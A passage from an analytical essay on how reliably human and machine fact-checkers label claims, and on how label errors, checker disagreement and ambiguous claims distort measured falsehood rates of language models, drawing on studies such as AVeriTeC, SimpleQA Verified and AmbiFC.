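In one conflict over focus, the claim was that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay raise. Both organisations found that salaries had not changed. Snopes rated the claim "False", but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had risen. The only contradiction concerned the politician Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes read this as being about illegal immigrants and PolitiFact read it as including any American, so they disagreed about whether Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship.

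The two organisations contradicted each other on only one of 749 claims, which suggests that both have a good grasp of the facts. An evaluator still may not be able to swap one organisation's labels for the other's, because counting falsehoods requires a cutoff on the rating scale, and a claim that one organisation rates "Unproven" and the other "False" may fall on different sides of it. Only the 57 mismatched pairs can clearly be excluded from the comparison. Without them, the ratings match on 521 of 692 claims, or 75 percent.

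Even that figure may be too high. Lee, Xiong and colleagues examined only the conflicting pairs by hand, so some of the 521 matching ratings may also belong to different claims. The organisations also did not always work independently. When PolitiFact rejected a rumour that the rapper DMX had been vaccinated shortly before his heart attack, its article cited the Snopes check from three days earlier.

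Professional fact-checkers also mostly pick claims that look suspicious, so their mix of claims is very different from the one in a typical test of a language model. Only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes' rated a claim true or mostly true. Their agreement therefore comes mainly from false claims, and is weak evidence of how well they would agree on the few falsehoods in a mostly accurate text.

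The effect of the rating scale is clearer in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), which compares PolitiFact's and *The Washington Post*'s checks of false and misleading statements by Donald Trump during his first presidency. The two organisations agreed moderately on how deceptive the statements were and almost completely on whether they were true. A coarse scale makes agreement easier. But these statements, too, were mostly ones that a fact-checker had already found doubtful, which should make it even easier to agree on whether they were true.

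Some studies report correlations between ratings instead of agreement. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers research 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. They also asked 1,128 Americans to rate the same articles from the headline and opening lines alone. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group of these laypeople correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with one another.

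This result often helps anyone who needs cheap labels, but how much it helps depends on how closely the professionals agreed with each other. The laypeople also had the advantage of averaging, which removes much of the noise in individual ratings. A correlation measures whether people rank articles similarly, which they can do without giving them the same labels. If one checker rated every article a point lower than another, their ratings would correlate perfectly, but the first could label many more articles false.

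### Searching separately or reading the same passage

Two checkers who search the web separately may reach different verdicts because they find different pages. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) measured agreement under roughly these conditions. Its dataset contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. For each claim, a contract worker used the organisation's article as a guide, wrote questions, answered them from documents linked in the article or found through a search, and chose a verdict of supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.

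A second group of workers repeated this process for 100 claims. The published kappa of 0.619 measures agreement between these contract workers, not between the 50 professional organisations.

This kappa also differs from Cohen's because it assumes that guessing would produce each of the four verdicts equally often, making chance agreement 25 percent. Its value corresponds to the workers choosing the same verdict on about 71 percent of claims. Fleiss' kappa, which takes into account that most of the claims were refuted, was only 0.503 for the same labels. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first kappa indicates "substantial" agreement and Fleiss' kappa "moderate" agreement.

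The 100 claims had also passed a filter that probably removed some of the hardest cases. Before a claim entered the dataset, a second worker had to reach the same verdict from the first worker's questions and answers. If the verdicts differed, new workers repeated the process, and the team discarded the claim if their verdicts differed too. About a quarter of the claims in the dataset needed a second attempt.

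Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims from their Japanese dataset, together with the passage behind each original label, so the annotators did not have to search for evidence. All three sets of labels agreed on 94 percent of the claims, compared with 71 percent in the other study. One would expect shared evidence to increase agreement, but the difference cannot be attributed to that alone, because the two studies also used different claims and verdicts.

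When annotators judge a claim using the same passage, high agreement shows only that they interpret the passage in the same way. If the first annotator had picked an outdated or misleading passage, the others would probably still have agreed with the resulting label. To learn how reproducible a falsehood rate is, an evaluator needs the second checker to repeat the search for evidence as well.

### People checking the output of language models

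In their test of machine-written biographies, Min and colleagues had two freelancers label the same tenth of the data. The table compares the freelancers' agreement with the share of unsupported facts. The kappas are rough estimates from the published label shares, assuming the doubly labelled facts had the same mix of labels as the rest.

| Model | Unsupported facts | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
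|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 43% | 96% | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 32% | 90% | 0.82 |
| PerplexityAI | 12% | 88% | 0.73 |

The freelancers disagreed most about text from PerplexityAI, the model with the fewest unsupported facts. If the models' texts had differed only in how rare unsupported facts were, percent agreement should have risen as those facts became rarer, as in the two-checker example above. Most likely, PerplexityAI's text was harder to judge because it often copied subjective or irrelevant material from web pages.

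InstructGPT's output had about eleven unsupported facts for every disputed one, while PerplexityAI's had about as many disputed facts as unsupported ones. Some of the PerplexityAI disputes may have been between "supported" and "irrelevant", which would not affect the count of unsupported facts.

Min and colleagues attributed about 70 percent of the freelancers' disagreements to facts whose support was debatable. One example was the statement that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, since he had produced one music video. Another 21 percent were annotation mistakes, which more training might reduce, though it would not settle the debatable cases.

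*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study of commercial AI tools for legal research, used 202 questions and had legal experts grade each answer as correct, incomplete or hallucinated. One of three labellers graded each answer first. A fourth, relying only on the written instructions, then graded a random sample of 48 answers without seeing the earlier labels or discussing the task with the others. This design is demanding because it tests whether a newcomer can apply the instructions without other guidance.

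The fourth labeller matched the original grade on 85.4 percent of answers, and kappa was 0.77. This kappa is far higher than the 0.32 in the 1,000-claim example, even though raw agreement is lower. The legal grades were spread over three common outcomes, so two people guessing would have matched only about 37 percent of the time.

Seven disputed grades in a sample of 48 don't undermine the study's main conclusion that false or misleading answers were common. Two of the tools gave such answers to more than one question in six, and a third did so for one in three. But the same check would be almost useless for a tool that hallucinated in 1 percent of its answers, because a sample of 48 would probably contain no hallucinations.

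Agreement between people can also be a baseline for evaluating a machine checker. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), two researchers and GPT-4 judged whether a model contradicted itself when asked the same legal question repeatedly. The researchers had a kappa of 0.79 with each other. GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.87 with one researcher and 0.77 with the other, so the first researcher agreed more with GPT-4 than with the second researcher.

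The researchers took this result as good justification for using GPT-4 for the task, which seems reasonable. But all three judges had the answers in front of them and none had to search for evidence, so the result does not show that GPT-4 could replace a person who has to research a claim. It also does not show how often all three were wrong together.

### Five language models on the same claims

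*Beyond Benchmarks*, published in July 2026, compares five language models as fact-checkers. Its publisher, Lenz, runs a fact-checking service and so has a commercial interest in showing that people should not rely on a single model. But Lenz has released the individual verdicts, so others can check its counts.

*Beyond Benchmarks* uses 1,000 recent claims that people had submitted to the service. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI could search the web and had to rate each claim "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False". A second Anthropic model was used when the first failed to return a verdict. The models all gave the same verdict on 37 percent of the 997 claims with a full set of verdicts.

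The headline figure of 63 percent, the share of claims on which the panel split, makes the disagreement look worse than it was. It depends on the size of the panel, because adding a model can never make a split panel unanimous. Agreement between pairs of models does not depend on panel size in this way, and it ranged from 49 to 76 percent and averaged about 63 percent. The contract workers in the *AVeriTeC* study agreed somewhat more often, at about 71 percent, but they chose from four verdicts instead of five and worked on different claims.

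Many of the splits were also small. On 40 percent of the claims, the verdicts differed by only one step, such as "True" against "Mostly True". On 23 percent, at least two models were two or more steps apart, and on 3 percent one model chose "True" and another "False". The models were unanimous on about half of the claims for which most of the panel chose "True" or "False", but on only about a tenth of those for which most chose one of the middle verdicts.

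Krippendorff's alpha, which takes these distances into account, was 0.77. Krippendorff recommended relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. By that standard, the models tend to agree, but one model's verdicts cannot be substituted for another's.

The choice of model affects the measured falsehood rate most when only "False" verdicts count. The rate for the same claims then ranges from 11 percent with Perplexity's model to 23 percent with Google's. If "Mostly False" verdicts also count, the five models' rates lie between about 23 and 28 percent, so much of the difference comes from how readily each model uses the middle of the scale. As in the 1,000-claim example, models with similar totals may still have flagged different claims. Lenz collected no human reference labels, so the comparison cannot show which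 model's verdicts are more accurate.

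## How often fact-checkers are wrong

Checkers who agree can both be wrong, and SciFact, a public set of labelled scientific claims, contains a likely example. It labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, because one study found no convincing link between the disease and common variants of the gene. The study's abstract also reports that carriers of a rare variant had roughly twice the usual odds of the disease, though with a wide margin of error. Huang and colleagues, who came across the label while testing their own checker, list the claim as false. A second annotator who skimmed the abstract could easily have confirmed the original label.

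Annotators may also agree because one defers to another. In a pilot for their study of machine-written research reports, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators often went along with the first when the topic was slightly outside their own speciality. This can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Measuring a fact-checker's accuracy requires reference labels more reliable than the checker's own. Researchers either plant claims they already know to be true or false, or have people relabel existing claims more carefully. Planted claims have reliable labels but are partly artificial. Relabelling avoids this problem by using real claims, though the new labels can still be wrong.

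### Hidden claims with known answers

Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims they already knew to be true or false among the sentences their specialists were checking. They made 120 of these by inserting an error into a sentence from a real report. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers. In another, they changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 claims were true. Each was narrow and cited a source, and both a language model and a person had confirmed that the source supported it.

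The specialists were doctoral students who had published in the field, had proposed the research questions themselves and had chosen the reports they felt most confident about checking. They knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Even so, they labelled only 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8 percent). Mistakes in the answer key explain few of their errors, because the specialists accepted 99.3 percent of the answers when they saw them afterwards.

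Since 120 of the 143 claims contained errors, the score mostly reflects the specialists' sensitivity. They caught between 53 percent of the errors (64 of 120), if they got all 23 true claims right, and 73 percent (87 of 120), if they got all 23 wrong. Their false-positive rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Separate results for the 23 true claims would not have shown how often the checker wrongly flags true claims precisely enough to help estimate a low falsehood rate. A checker that wrongly flags 12 percent of true claims still has about a 5 percent chance of getting all 23 right.

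The sensitivity figure may understate how often fact-checkers catch typical machine errors. Huang and colleagues based the planted errors on mistakes they had seen in real reports, but a small edit to a plausible sentence may be harder to spot than a typical machine error.

Over three further rounds, the specialists reviewed verdicts and reasons from progressively stronger machine checkers and decided whether to change their own labels. Their accuracy rose to 80.4, then 85.3 and finally 90.9 percent. In the last round, they labelled 130 claims correctly and 13 incorrectly, so their sensitivity was at least 89 percent. Their false-positive rate could still have been as high as 57 percent, because all 13 mistakes could have been on the 23 true claims.

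In the first of these rounds, the specialists initially labelled 56 claims wrongly. The machine was right on 40 of those, and the specialists accepted its verdict on 32. Both were wrong on the other 16, and the specialists corrected none of them. The machine was also wrong on 23 claims that the specialists had labelled correctly, but it misled them on only four.

The specialists and the machine both got those 16 claims wrong, which gives a direct measure of their shared error. If verdicts are either "supported" or "unsupported", the two agreed on 80 claims and were right about 64, so one in five of their shared verdicts was wrong. This proportion would probably be lower in a sample with fewer planted errors.

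### Machine checkers on the same reports

Huang and colleagues also ran several machine checkers on 621 sentences from the reports, including the planted ones, and compared the verdicts with the specialists' final labels. They published the share of supported sentences that each checker accepted (its recall). Subtracting this from 100 percent gives the false-positive rate. Sensitivity can be estimated from the published accuracy and precision.

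One of the checkers was SAFE, a 2024 system that splits text into separate facts, searches Google for each one and judges it from the short extracts in the search results. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, SAFE caught about 80 percent of the unsupported sentences but wrongly flagged 59 percent of the supported ones.

Huang and colleagues explain that checkers of this type often default to "unsupported" when the search finds nothing useful. One flagged fact was enough to fail a whole sentence, which raised the false-positive rate further. If a checker has a false-positive rate of 20 percent per fact and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail 59 percent of sentences that contain four correct facts. SAFE was also built for simpler facts than those in research reports, so its false-positive rate on an ordinary biography could be much lower.

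GPT-Researcher, a research tool adapted for checking, wrongly flagged only 1.1 percent of supported sentences, but it caught only about a quarter of the unsupported ones because it tended to accept sources that merely covered the same topic. With these error rates, it would report a falsehood rate of about 1.2 percent for a model whose true rate was 0.5 percent, and roughly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

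The team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, had a false-positive rate of 8.1 percent and a sensitivity of about 80 percent when running on GPT-5. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the specialists had revised the reference labels after reading this same checker's arguments. Wherever they accepted a bad argument, the test counts the checker's mistake as a correct verdict.

### Relabelling the claims that models dispute

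Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so researchers often use language models to pick out labels that may be wrong first. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, applied this method to four datasets from the TRUE collection. Each example pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the second is consistent with the first. The researchers compared the labels on 160 examples from each dataset with the combined verdict of four language models.

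Going by the published percentages, the models' verdicts differed from the original labels on 182 of the 640 examples. Two of the researchers then judged those examples without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts, and discussed any they disagreed on. Their final judgments matched the models' verdicts on 84 examples and the original labels on 98.

The original labels were wrong on at least 84 of the 640 examples (13 percent), and the models were wrong on at least 98 (15 percent). Both rates could be higher, because nobody relabelled the 458 examples where the models and the labels agreed, and both may be wrong on some of them.

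The datasets' creators had measured agreement between annotators when they made the original labels, so the two kinds of figure can be compared.

| Dataset | Agreement reported by its creators | Labels found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | Fleiss' kappa 0.70 | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | Krippendorff's alpha 0.70 | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 | 8.1% |
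| PAWS (paraphrases) | 94.7% match with the majority label | 6.2% |

The first three datasets have almost the same agreement score, but BEGIN has more than twice the error rate of VitaminC. Each percentage comes from only 160 examples, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between BEGIN and VitaminC is too large to be due to chance.

Some of the errors were simple. In one BEGIN example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the second text, "She is the nominee in 2016", was originally labelled "inconsistent". Other cases were harder to judge. The two relabellers agreed on only 76 percent of the examples they judged before their discussion, and on 93 percent afterwards.

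Crowd workers did far worse on this task. Nahum and colleagues had three workers label each of 400 examples, and the workers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.07). Their majority verdicts were close to random when checked against either the original or the corrected labels, even though the researchers had reviewed the work and rejected poor submissions. The workers had met only minimal entry requirements and had no special training. Those who labelled more examples were more accurate, either because they improved with practice or because careful workers stayed longer, but most stopped after a few.

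Experts' labels can also be wrong. In the ExpertQA dataset, specialists rated sentences from machine-written answers to their own questions. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval, an automated fact-checker, on 200 of these sentences, half rated "definitely correct" and half "definitely incorrect". Its verdicts differed from the specialists' ratings on 90 sentences, 14 of which made no factual claim. New experts judged a random sample of 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

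If that proportion held for all 76, about 71 of the 200 original ratings (35 percent) were wrong. In one of them, a specialist rated as correct the statement that an in-memory database does not keep data on disk, although many do. The estimate is rough because the new experts could use language models while judging and may have made some of the same mistakes as the machine checker. ExpertQA also doesn't give reasons for its ratings, so it is hard to tell whether the original specialists had overlooked something or had a good argument.

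### Which way the labels err

None of these relabelling results shows how many of the wrong labels were true claims marked false, but the published totals sometimes limit what that number could be.

In Nahum and colleagues' sample of 160 summaries, about 17 had the label "consistent", and 27 labels were wrong. At most 17 of the errors could be "consistent" labels, so at least ten consistent summaries must have been labelled "inconsistent". The false-positive rate is lowest if all 27 errors were of this second kind. In that case, 44 summaries were consistent, and the annotators wrongly flagged 27 of them, or 61 percent. The annotators may have been applying a stricter standard than the relabellers, but using these labels to count false summaries would give far too high a rate.

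The direction of the errors can also be partly worked out from a larger audit. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,749 statements, each paired with a document that might support it, from 14 datasets. Four language models checked every statement, and other models screened the reasoning wherever a verdict contradicted the label. Two annotators then inspected each of the 344 statements that remained.

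The two annotators found 117 wrong labels and 68 cases in which the label was right and the model wrong. They judged the other 159 ambiguous. So when a model gave a coherent argument against a label and the statement had a clear answer, the model was right more often than the label. But the decisions were difficult. The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4 percent of the statements, and many cases needed a second round.

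Before the audit, 876 statements were labelled "supported" and 873 "not supported". After the audit corrected labels and removed ambiguous statements, the counts were 898 and 693. The supported group grew despite any removals, so most corrections must have changed "not supported" to "supported". At least about 70 of the 117 wrong labels were corrected in this direction, and possibly all of them.

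If the uninspected labels were right, the original annotators wrongly flagged between 8 and 13 percent of the supported statements. Their sensitivity was at least 93 percent. If these annotators checked an AI system's statements with the same error rates, they too would greatly overstate a low falsehood rate.

That condition may not hold, because Seo and colleagues selected equal numbers of statements with each label. At least about 8 percent of the "not supported" labels were wrong. If only a tenth of a dataset's labels were "not supported" and 8 percent of those were wrong, the false-positive rate would be just under 1 percent. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall error rate to the full datasets, because they also filtered out nearly half of the original statements as unclear or too easy.

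### Label errors counted as model errors

When a reference label is wrong, a test penalises the models that judge the claim correctly. Seo and colleagues scored models on a scale that averages performance on supported and unsupported statements. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored 72.7 before the repairs and 85.4 after them. Part of that gain came from removing ambiguous statements. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine after the repairs.

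Nahum and colleagues saw a similar shift with corrected labels. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73 to 83 percent, so more than a third of its apparent errors had come from the labels. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on examples from the same four datasets, fell from second place to eighth out of nine, probably because it had learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Seo and colleagues cite similar corrections to tests of reasoning and general knowledge, including the "platinum" benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues published in 2025.

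Errors can persist for years because benchmark builders reuse older data. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined seven benchmarks made up of multiple-choice questions or pairs of competing answers. They found mistakes that later benchmarks had copied from earlier ones, sometimes into many variants of the same question. Other wrong labels came from mechanical rules, such as marking an answer correct because it had the required format. In one mislabelled item on Japanese business etiquette, the answer marked as better includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

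The audit flagged items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the official answer. Of about 19,000 items, it flagged 874, and 81 percent of those (about 710) were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Only 3 percent of the remaining items had the same faults, but that is still roughly 550 items, so the method seems to have missed a large share of the faulty ones. The reference labels came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which makes these figures less reliable than a count by human experts.

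Land and Bikel also found that labelling errors in the benchmark inflated the scores of Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates the quality of other models' answers. It matched the official label on 78 percent of the items identified as mislabelled, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Its training data may have included the labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

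### The repairs to SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024 to test what models know without searching the web. For every question, two people had each supplied a source. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) still found wrong answers in the answer key, and in *SimpleQA Verified* they produced a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both versions.

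The 77 percent of questions removed from SimpleQA is not its error rate, because most of the cuts dealt with other problems. For example, 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and others relied on sources whose publishers restrict how AI companies use their pages. Haas and colleagues compared the sources only after these cuts, when 1,218 questions were left. They then removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers, and another 44 whose numerical answers differed by more than 5 percent between sources.

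Together these make up 12 percent of the 1,218 questions. This is not the answer key's error rate, because some removed questions were ambiguous and Haas and colleagues corrected other wrong answers without removing the question. The earlier cuts may also have raised the share of bad questions. When choosing between similar questions, the team preferred those on which three leading models had all been marked wrong, and an error in the key could cause that.

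The repairs changed a model's score even though the model stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those it attempted, rose from 54.0 to 56.5 as Haas and colleagues removed and corrected questions. It rose again, to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, when they replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges. The score fell to 55.6 in the final version because the team then dropped 73 questions that leading models found easy.

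Even with a good answer key, the language model that grades the answers can make mistakes. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's original grader score the same answers ten times and looked at those whose scores varied most. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the answer key gives 200. A model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. The original instructions required a match to the last significant figure, but the grader was inconsistent about accepting such approximations. The new instructions specify the acceptable range for each numerical question.

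### What the studies reveal about false positives

The table lists the sensitivity (s) and false-positive rate (f) that can be calculated from these studies, counting an "unsupported" or "inconsistent" label as a flag. A range means that the published totals allow more than one value. The figures for the relabelled datasets assume that every unchecked label was correct.

| Study | Checker and task | Reference label | s | f |
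|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Specialists alone, research reports | Known in advance | 53–73% | Unknown |
| Huang and colleagues | Specialists after three rounds of machine help | Known in advance | 89–100% | Unknown (at most 57%) |
| Huang and colleagues | SAFE, research reports | Specialists' final labels | About 80% | 59% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-Researcher, research reports | Specialists' final labels | About 25% | 1.1% |
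| Huang and colleagues | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, research reports | Specialists' final labels, revised with its help | About 80% | 8.1% |
| Nahum and colleagues | Original annotators, MNBM summaries | Two researchers, disputed labels only | 89–100% | At least 61% |
| Nahum and colleagues | Original annotators, VitaminC | Two researchers, disputed labels only | 85–100% | 0–13% |
| Seo and colleagues | Original annotators, 14 datasets | Pairs of annotators, disputed labels only | 93–100% | 8–13% |
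| Haas and colleagues | SimpleQA's answer key | Comparison of sources | Unknown | Unknown |
| Land and Bikel | Labels of seven benchmarks | GPT-5.4 | Unknown | Unknown |

The sensitivities for the original annotators are probably too high, because nobody rechecked the falsehoods that both they and the models missed.

The column for f has the most gaps, and most of its values come from difficult material with many unsupported claims. An evaluator measuring a falsehood rate near 1 percent needs f for ordinary, mostly true text, but none of these studies measured it on such text. The lowest value, 1.1 percent, is about as large as that falsehood rate, and it comes from a checker that missed about three-quarters of the unsupported sentences.

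## Claims with no single agreed verdict

Two careful checkers can disagree about an ambiguous claim without either making a mistake, so more training would not resolve the disagreement. Even a few such claims matter to the estimate when the falsehood rate is near 1 percent.

### Five causes of defensible disagreement

Some claims leave out context that decides whether they are true. In *AMBIFC* (2024), Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues collected seven verdicts on the claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", which annotators checked against a passage saying that Britain allows it without a licence. Five verdicts were "refuted", one was "neutral" and one was "supported". "Refuted" is right for Britain, but "neutral" is also reasonable because the claim does not name a country. "Supported" is hard to defend and may be a mistake.

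Other claims have a correct answer that the available evidence does not settle. Niwa and colleagues give the example of a claim that the baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. If none of the pages consulted gives the time of birth, the verdict depends on whether the evaluator treats unsupported claims as false or requires a contradiction. If one of the pages does give the time and a checker overlooks it, the checker has made a mistake.

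Checkers can also differ over how much approximation to allow. Seo and colleagues classed as ambiguous the claim that the average American man weighs "around 198 pounds", because the source document gives 197.9. Most people would surely accept "around 198" but might disagree about "around 200" or "around 205". It would be an error to reject the claim because men over 60 average 194.7 pounds, since that figure describes a different group.

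Authorities sometimes conflict. Most reference works name the Nile as the world's longest river, but some Brazilian researchers have measured the Amazon as longer. Two checkers who rely on different authorities can disagree even if both report their sources accurately. If one of them had instead misread a length in a table, the other could resolve the disagreement by pointing to the right row.

Finally, a claim may use evaluative wording. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could not verify that Japan allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for international students, because "large" has no agreed threshold. They could have checked the claim if it had given the figure of 22.2 billion yen. Annotators who disagree about whether that amount is "large" are applying different standards, not making a mistake such as reading billions as millions.

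If two checkers disagree and one can settle the dispute by pointing to something the other overlooked or misread, the other made a mistake. If both have read the same material, understand each other's reasoning and still disagree, the claim is probably ambiguous. An evaluator can often remove the ambiguity by specifying a country, a tolerance or a preferred authority in the instructions. But this means choosing which question to ask, and another evaluator could reasonably choose differently.

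### Five people reading the same passage

AmbiFC, the dataset with the skunk claim, contains about 10,700 claims that crowd workers wrote from yes-or-no questions people had asked a search engine. Annotators compared each claim with passages of up to 20 sentences from a Wikipedia page. Two annotators judged each passage first. If either found that it supported or refuted the claim, the team collected three more verdicts, so these passages have at least five. Passages that both annotators found neutral usually have only two.

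Annotators' agreement on the verdicts for passages was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.488. Annotators could mark a verdict as uncertain, or mark a neutral passage as relevant to the claim. Among passages with at least five verdicts, alpha was 0.553 where no annotator had used either mark and 0.206 where at least one had. Annotators therefore often seem to have known that another reading was possible.

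Carelessness explains only a small part of the disagreement. Glockner and colleagues reviewed about 12,500 annotation tasks and found that annotators had broken the guidelines, rather than held a different opinion, in 3.2 percent of them. At that rate, about 15 percent of passages with five verdicts would have at least one faulty verdict. But on 93 percent of the passages with an uncertainty mark, some annotators chose "neutral" and others did not. The reviewers used their own judgment to tell errors from differences of opinion, but they would have had to miss a great many errors to explain the difference between 15 and 93 percent.

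The annotators also marked which sentences they considered evidence. Glockner and colleagues looked at passages where at least two annotators chose each of two different verdicts. Agreement on the choice of sentences (alpha) was 0.264 among all annotators and 0.565 among those who reached the same verdict, which suggests that annotators with different verdicts relied on different sentences. Part of the difference is automatic, however, because annotators who find a passage neutral often mark no sentences.

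To find out what caused the disagreements, the team classified 384 pairs of claims and passages by the kind of inference a reader has to make. Vague words lowered agreement most. One claim was that Gibraltar coins "can be used in the UK". According to the passage, they match British coins in size and weight and sometimes circulate in Britain. The right verdict depends on whether "can" means that people manage to spend the coins or that the law allows it. Of the seven verdicts, four were "neutral", two were "refuted" and one was "supported".

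Underspecified claims, like the one about skunks, had almost as large an effect. Claims that the evidence makes likely but does not establish came next. After reading a passage explaining that most adults have four wisdom teeth but that more are possible, three annotators accepted the claim that having six is rare and two chose "neutral".

These kinds of inference, together with text length, negations and quantifiers, accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in agreement. Not all of that variation reflects ambiguity. Negation in a claim lowered agreement too, probably because it confused people and led them to make mistakes. One member of the team classified 364 of the 384 pairs alone, so another linguist might have sorted some of them differently.

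AmbiFC's annotators judged each claim against one passage at a time, so the dataset also cannot show how many claims would remain ambiguous after a full search. A page on American state law might have settled what the skunk claim meant for a particular reader, but the annotators had no such page.

### GrayFacts

Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 statements, and their audit classed 159 of them (9.1 percent) as ambiguous. They put these in a separate set called GrayFacts. A statement counted as ambiguous if the two annotators gave different verdicts on the language model's argument against the label, or if either annotator found something debatable in it.

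The team sorted the statements by the main cause of the ambiguity:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The document mentions only "Richardson", but the statement names Terry Richardson |
| Language | 29.6% | A bookmaker said "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the statement calls this an apology |
| Outside knowledge | 20.1% | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the statement calls it the Spanish ñ |
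| Numbers | 10.1% | "Around 198 pounds" for 197.9 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Many of these statements are ambiguous only because the checker had to rely on one document. A checker allowed to look up the photographer or the phonetic symbol could settle those two examples in a minute. But no further source would show whether the bookmaker's words amount to an apology.

The 9.1 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many claims would be ambiguous when checked against the open web, where outside knowledge is allowed. It may also be too low for the original datasets, because Seo and colleagues filtered out many unclear statements before the audit.

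### JSFactCheckBench

JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese dataset built by Niwa and colleagues, is closer to an ordinary test of a language model. Its 1,913 claims come from eleven models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim using up to ten web pages from approved sources.

| Final label | Claims | Share of all claims |
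|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Impossible to evaluate | 175 | 9.1% |

The 250 refuted claims make up 13 percent of all claims but 21 percent of those with a firm verdict. Both figures are correct, so a developer could quote the lower one and a critic the higher. Excluding only the 175 claims that nobody could evaluate gives 14 percent. If every claim without enough information were also false, 47 percent of the claims that can be evaluated would be false.

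These verdicts are missing mostly because the search was limited. Almost every claim had pages to check, but the annotators used only the approved sites, and the search excluded PDF files. A longer search would probably give a firm verdict on some of the 559 claims, though others, like the one about a birth time, might need a private record.

The rules for combining the three annotators' verdicts also affected these totals. A firm verdict overrides "not enough information", so if one annotator chooses "refuted" and the other two find too little evidence, the final label is "refuted". This is because an annotator who gives a firm verdict normally has to quote a passage, and that passage still counts as evidence even if the other two did not find or recognise it. The rule makes "not enough information" rarer than it would be under a majority vote.

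The rule also gives one annotator's mistake more influence. If each annotator independently had a 2 percent chance of misreading inconclusive pages as refuting a claim, nearly 6 percent of such claims would be labelled "refuted" under this rule, compared with about 0.1 percent under a majority vote. The same applies to wrong "supported" verdicts, so the published totals do not show whether the rule raised or lowered the refuted share of firm verdicts.

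By contrast, a claim is labelled "impossible to evaluate" only if all three annotators choose that label. If two think a claim is a matter of opinion and one finds support for it, the final label is "supported". The 9.1 percent therefore excludes every claim on which the annotators disagreed about whether it could be checked.

Under another rule, annotators mark a claim that something has not happened as supported if the pages contain no trace of the event. One such claim was that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. The rule is sensible, but a stricter evaluator could have labelled such claims "not enough information".

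### Three ways to count ambiguous claims

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) divides methods for handling disagreement into those that resolve it and those that keep it. For a falsehood rate, the main options are to force a verdict on every claim, put ambiguous claims in a separate category, or record the distribution of checkers' verdicts for each claim.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 claims, of which 50 (0.5 percent) are clearly false, 200 (2 percent) are ambiguous and the rest are clearly true. Five checkers label each claim true or false and make no mistakes on the clear ones. Three of the five choose "false" on 40 of the ambiguous claims, and only one does on the other 160.

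| Treatment of the 200 ambiguous claims | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|
| Count all as true | 0.50% |
| Put them in a third category and leave it out of the total | 0.51% |
| Force a verdict by majority vote | 0.90% |
| Count each by the share of checkers who chose "false" | 1.06% |
| Count all as false | 2.50% |

The rate of false statements can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, even though nobody has made a mistake. Unlike a margin of error, this range would not narrow with a larger sample of the same kind of claims.

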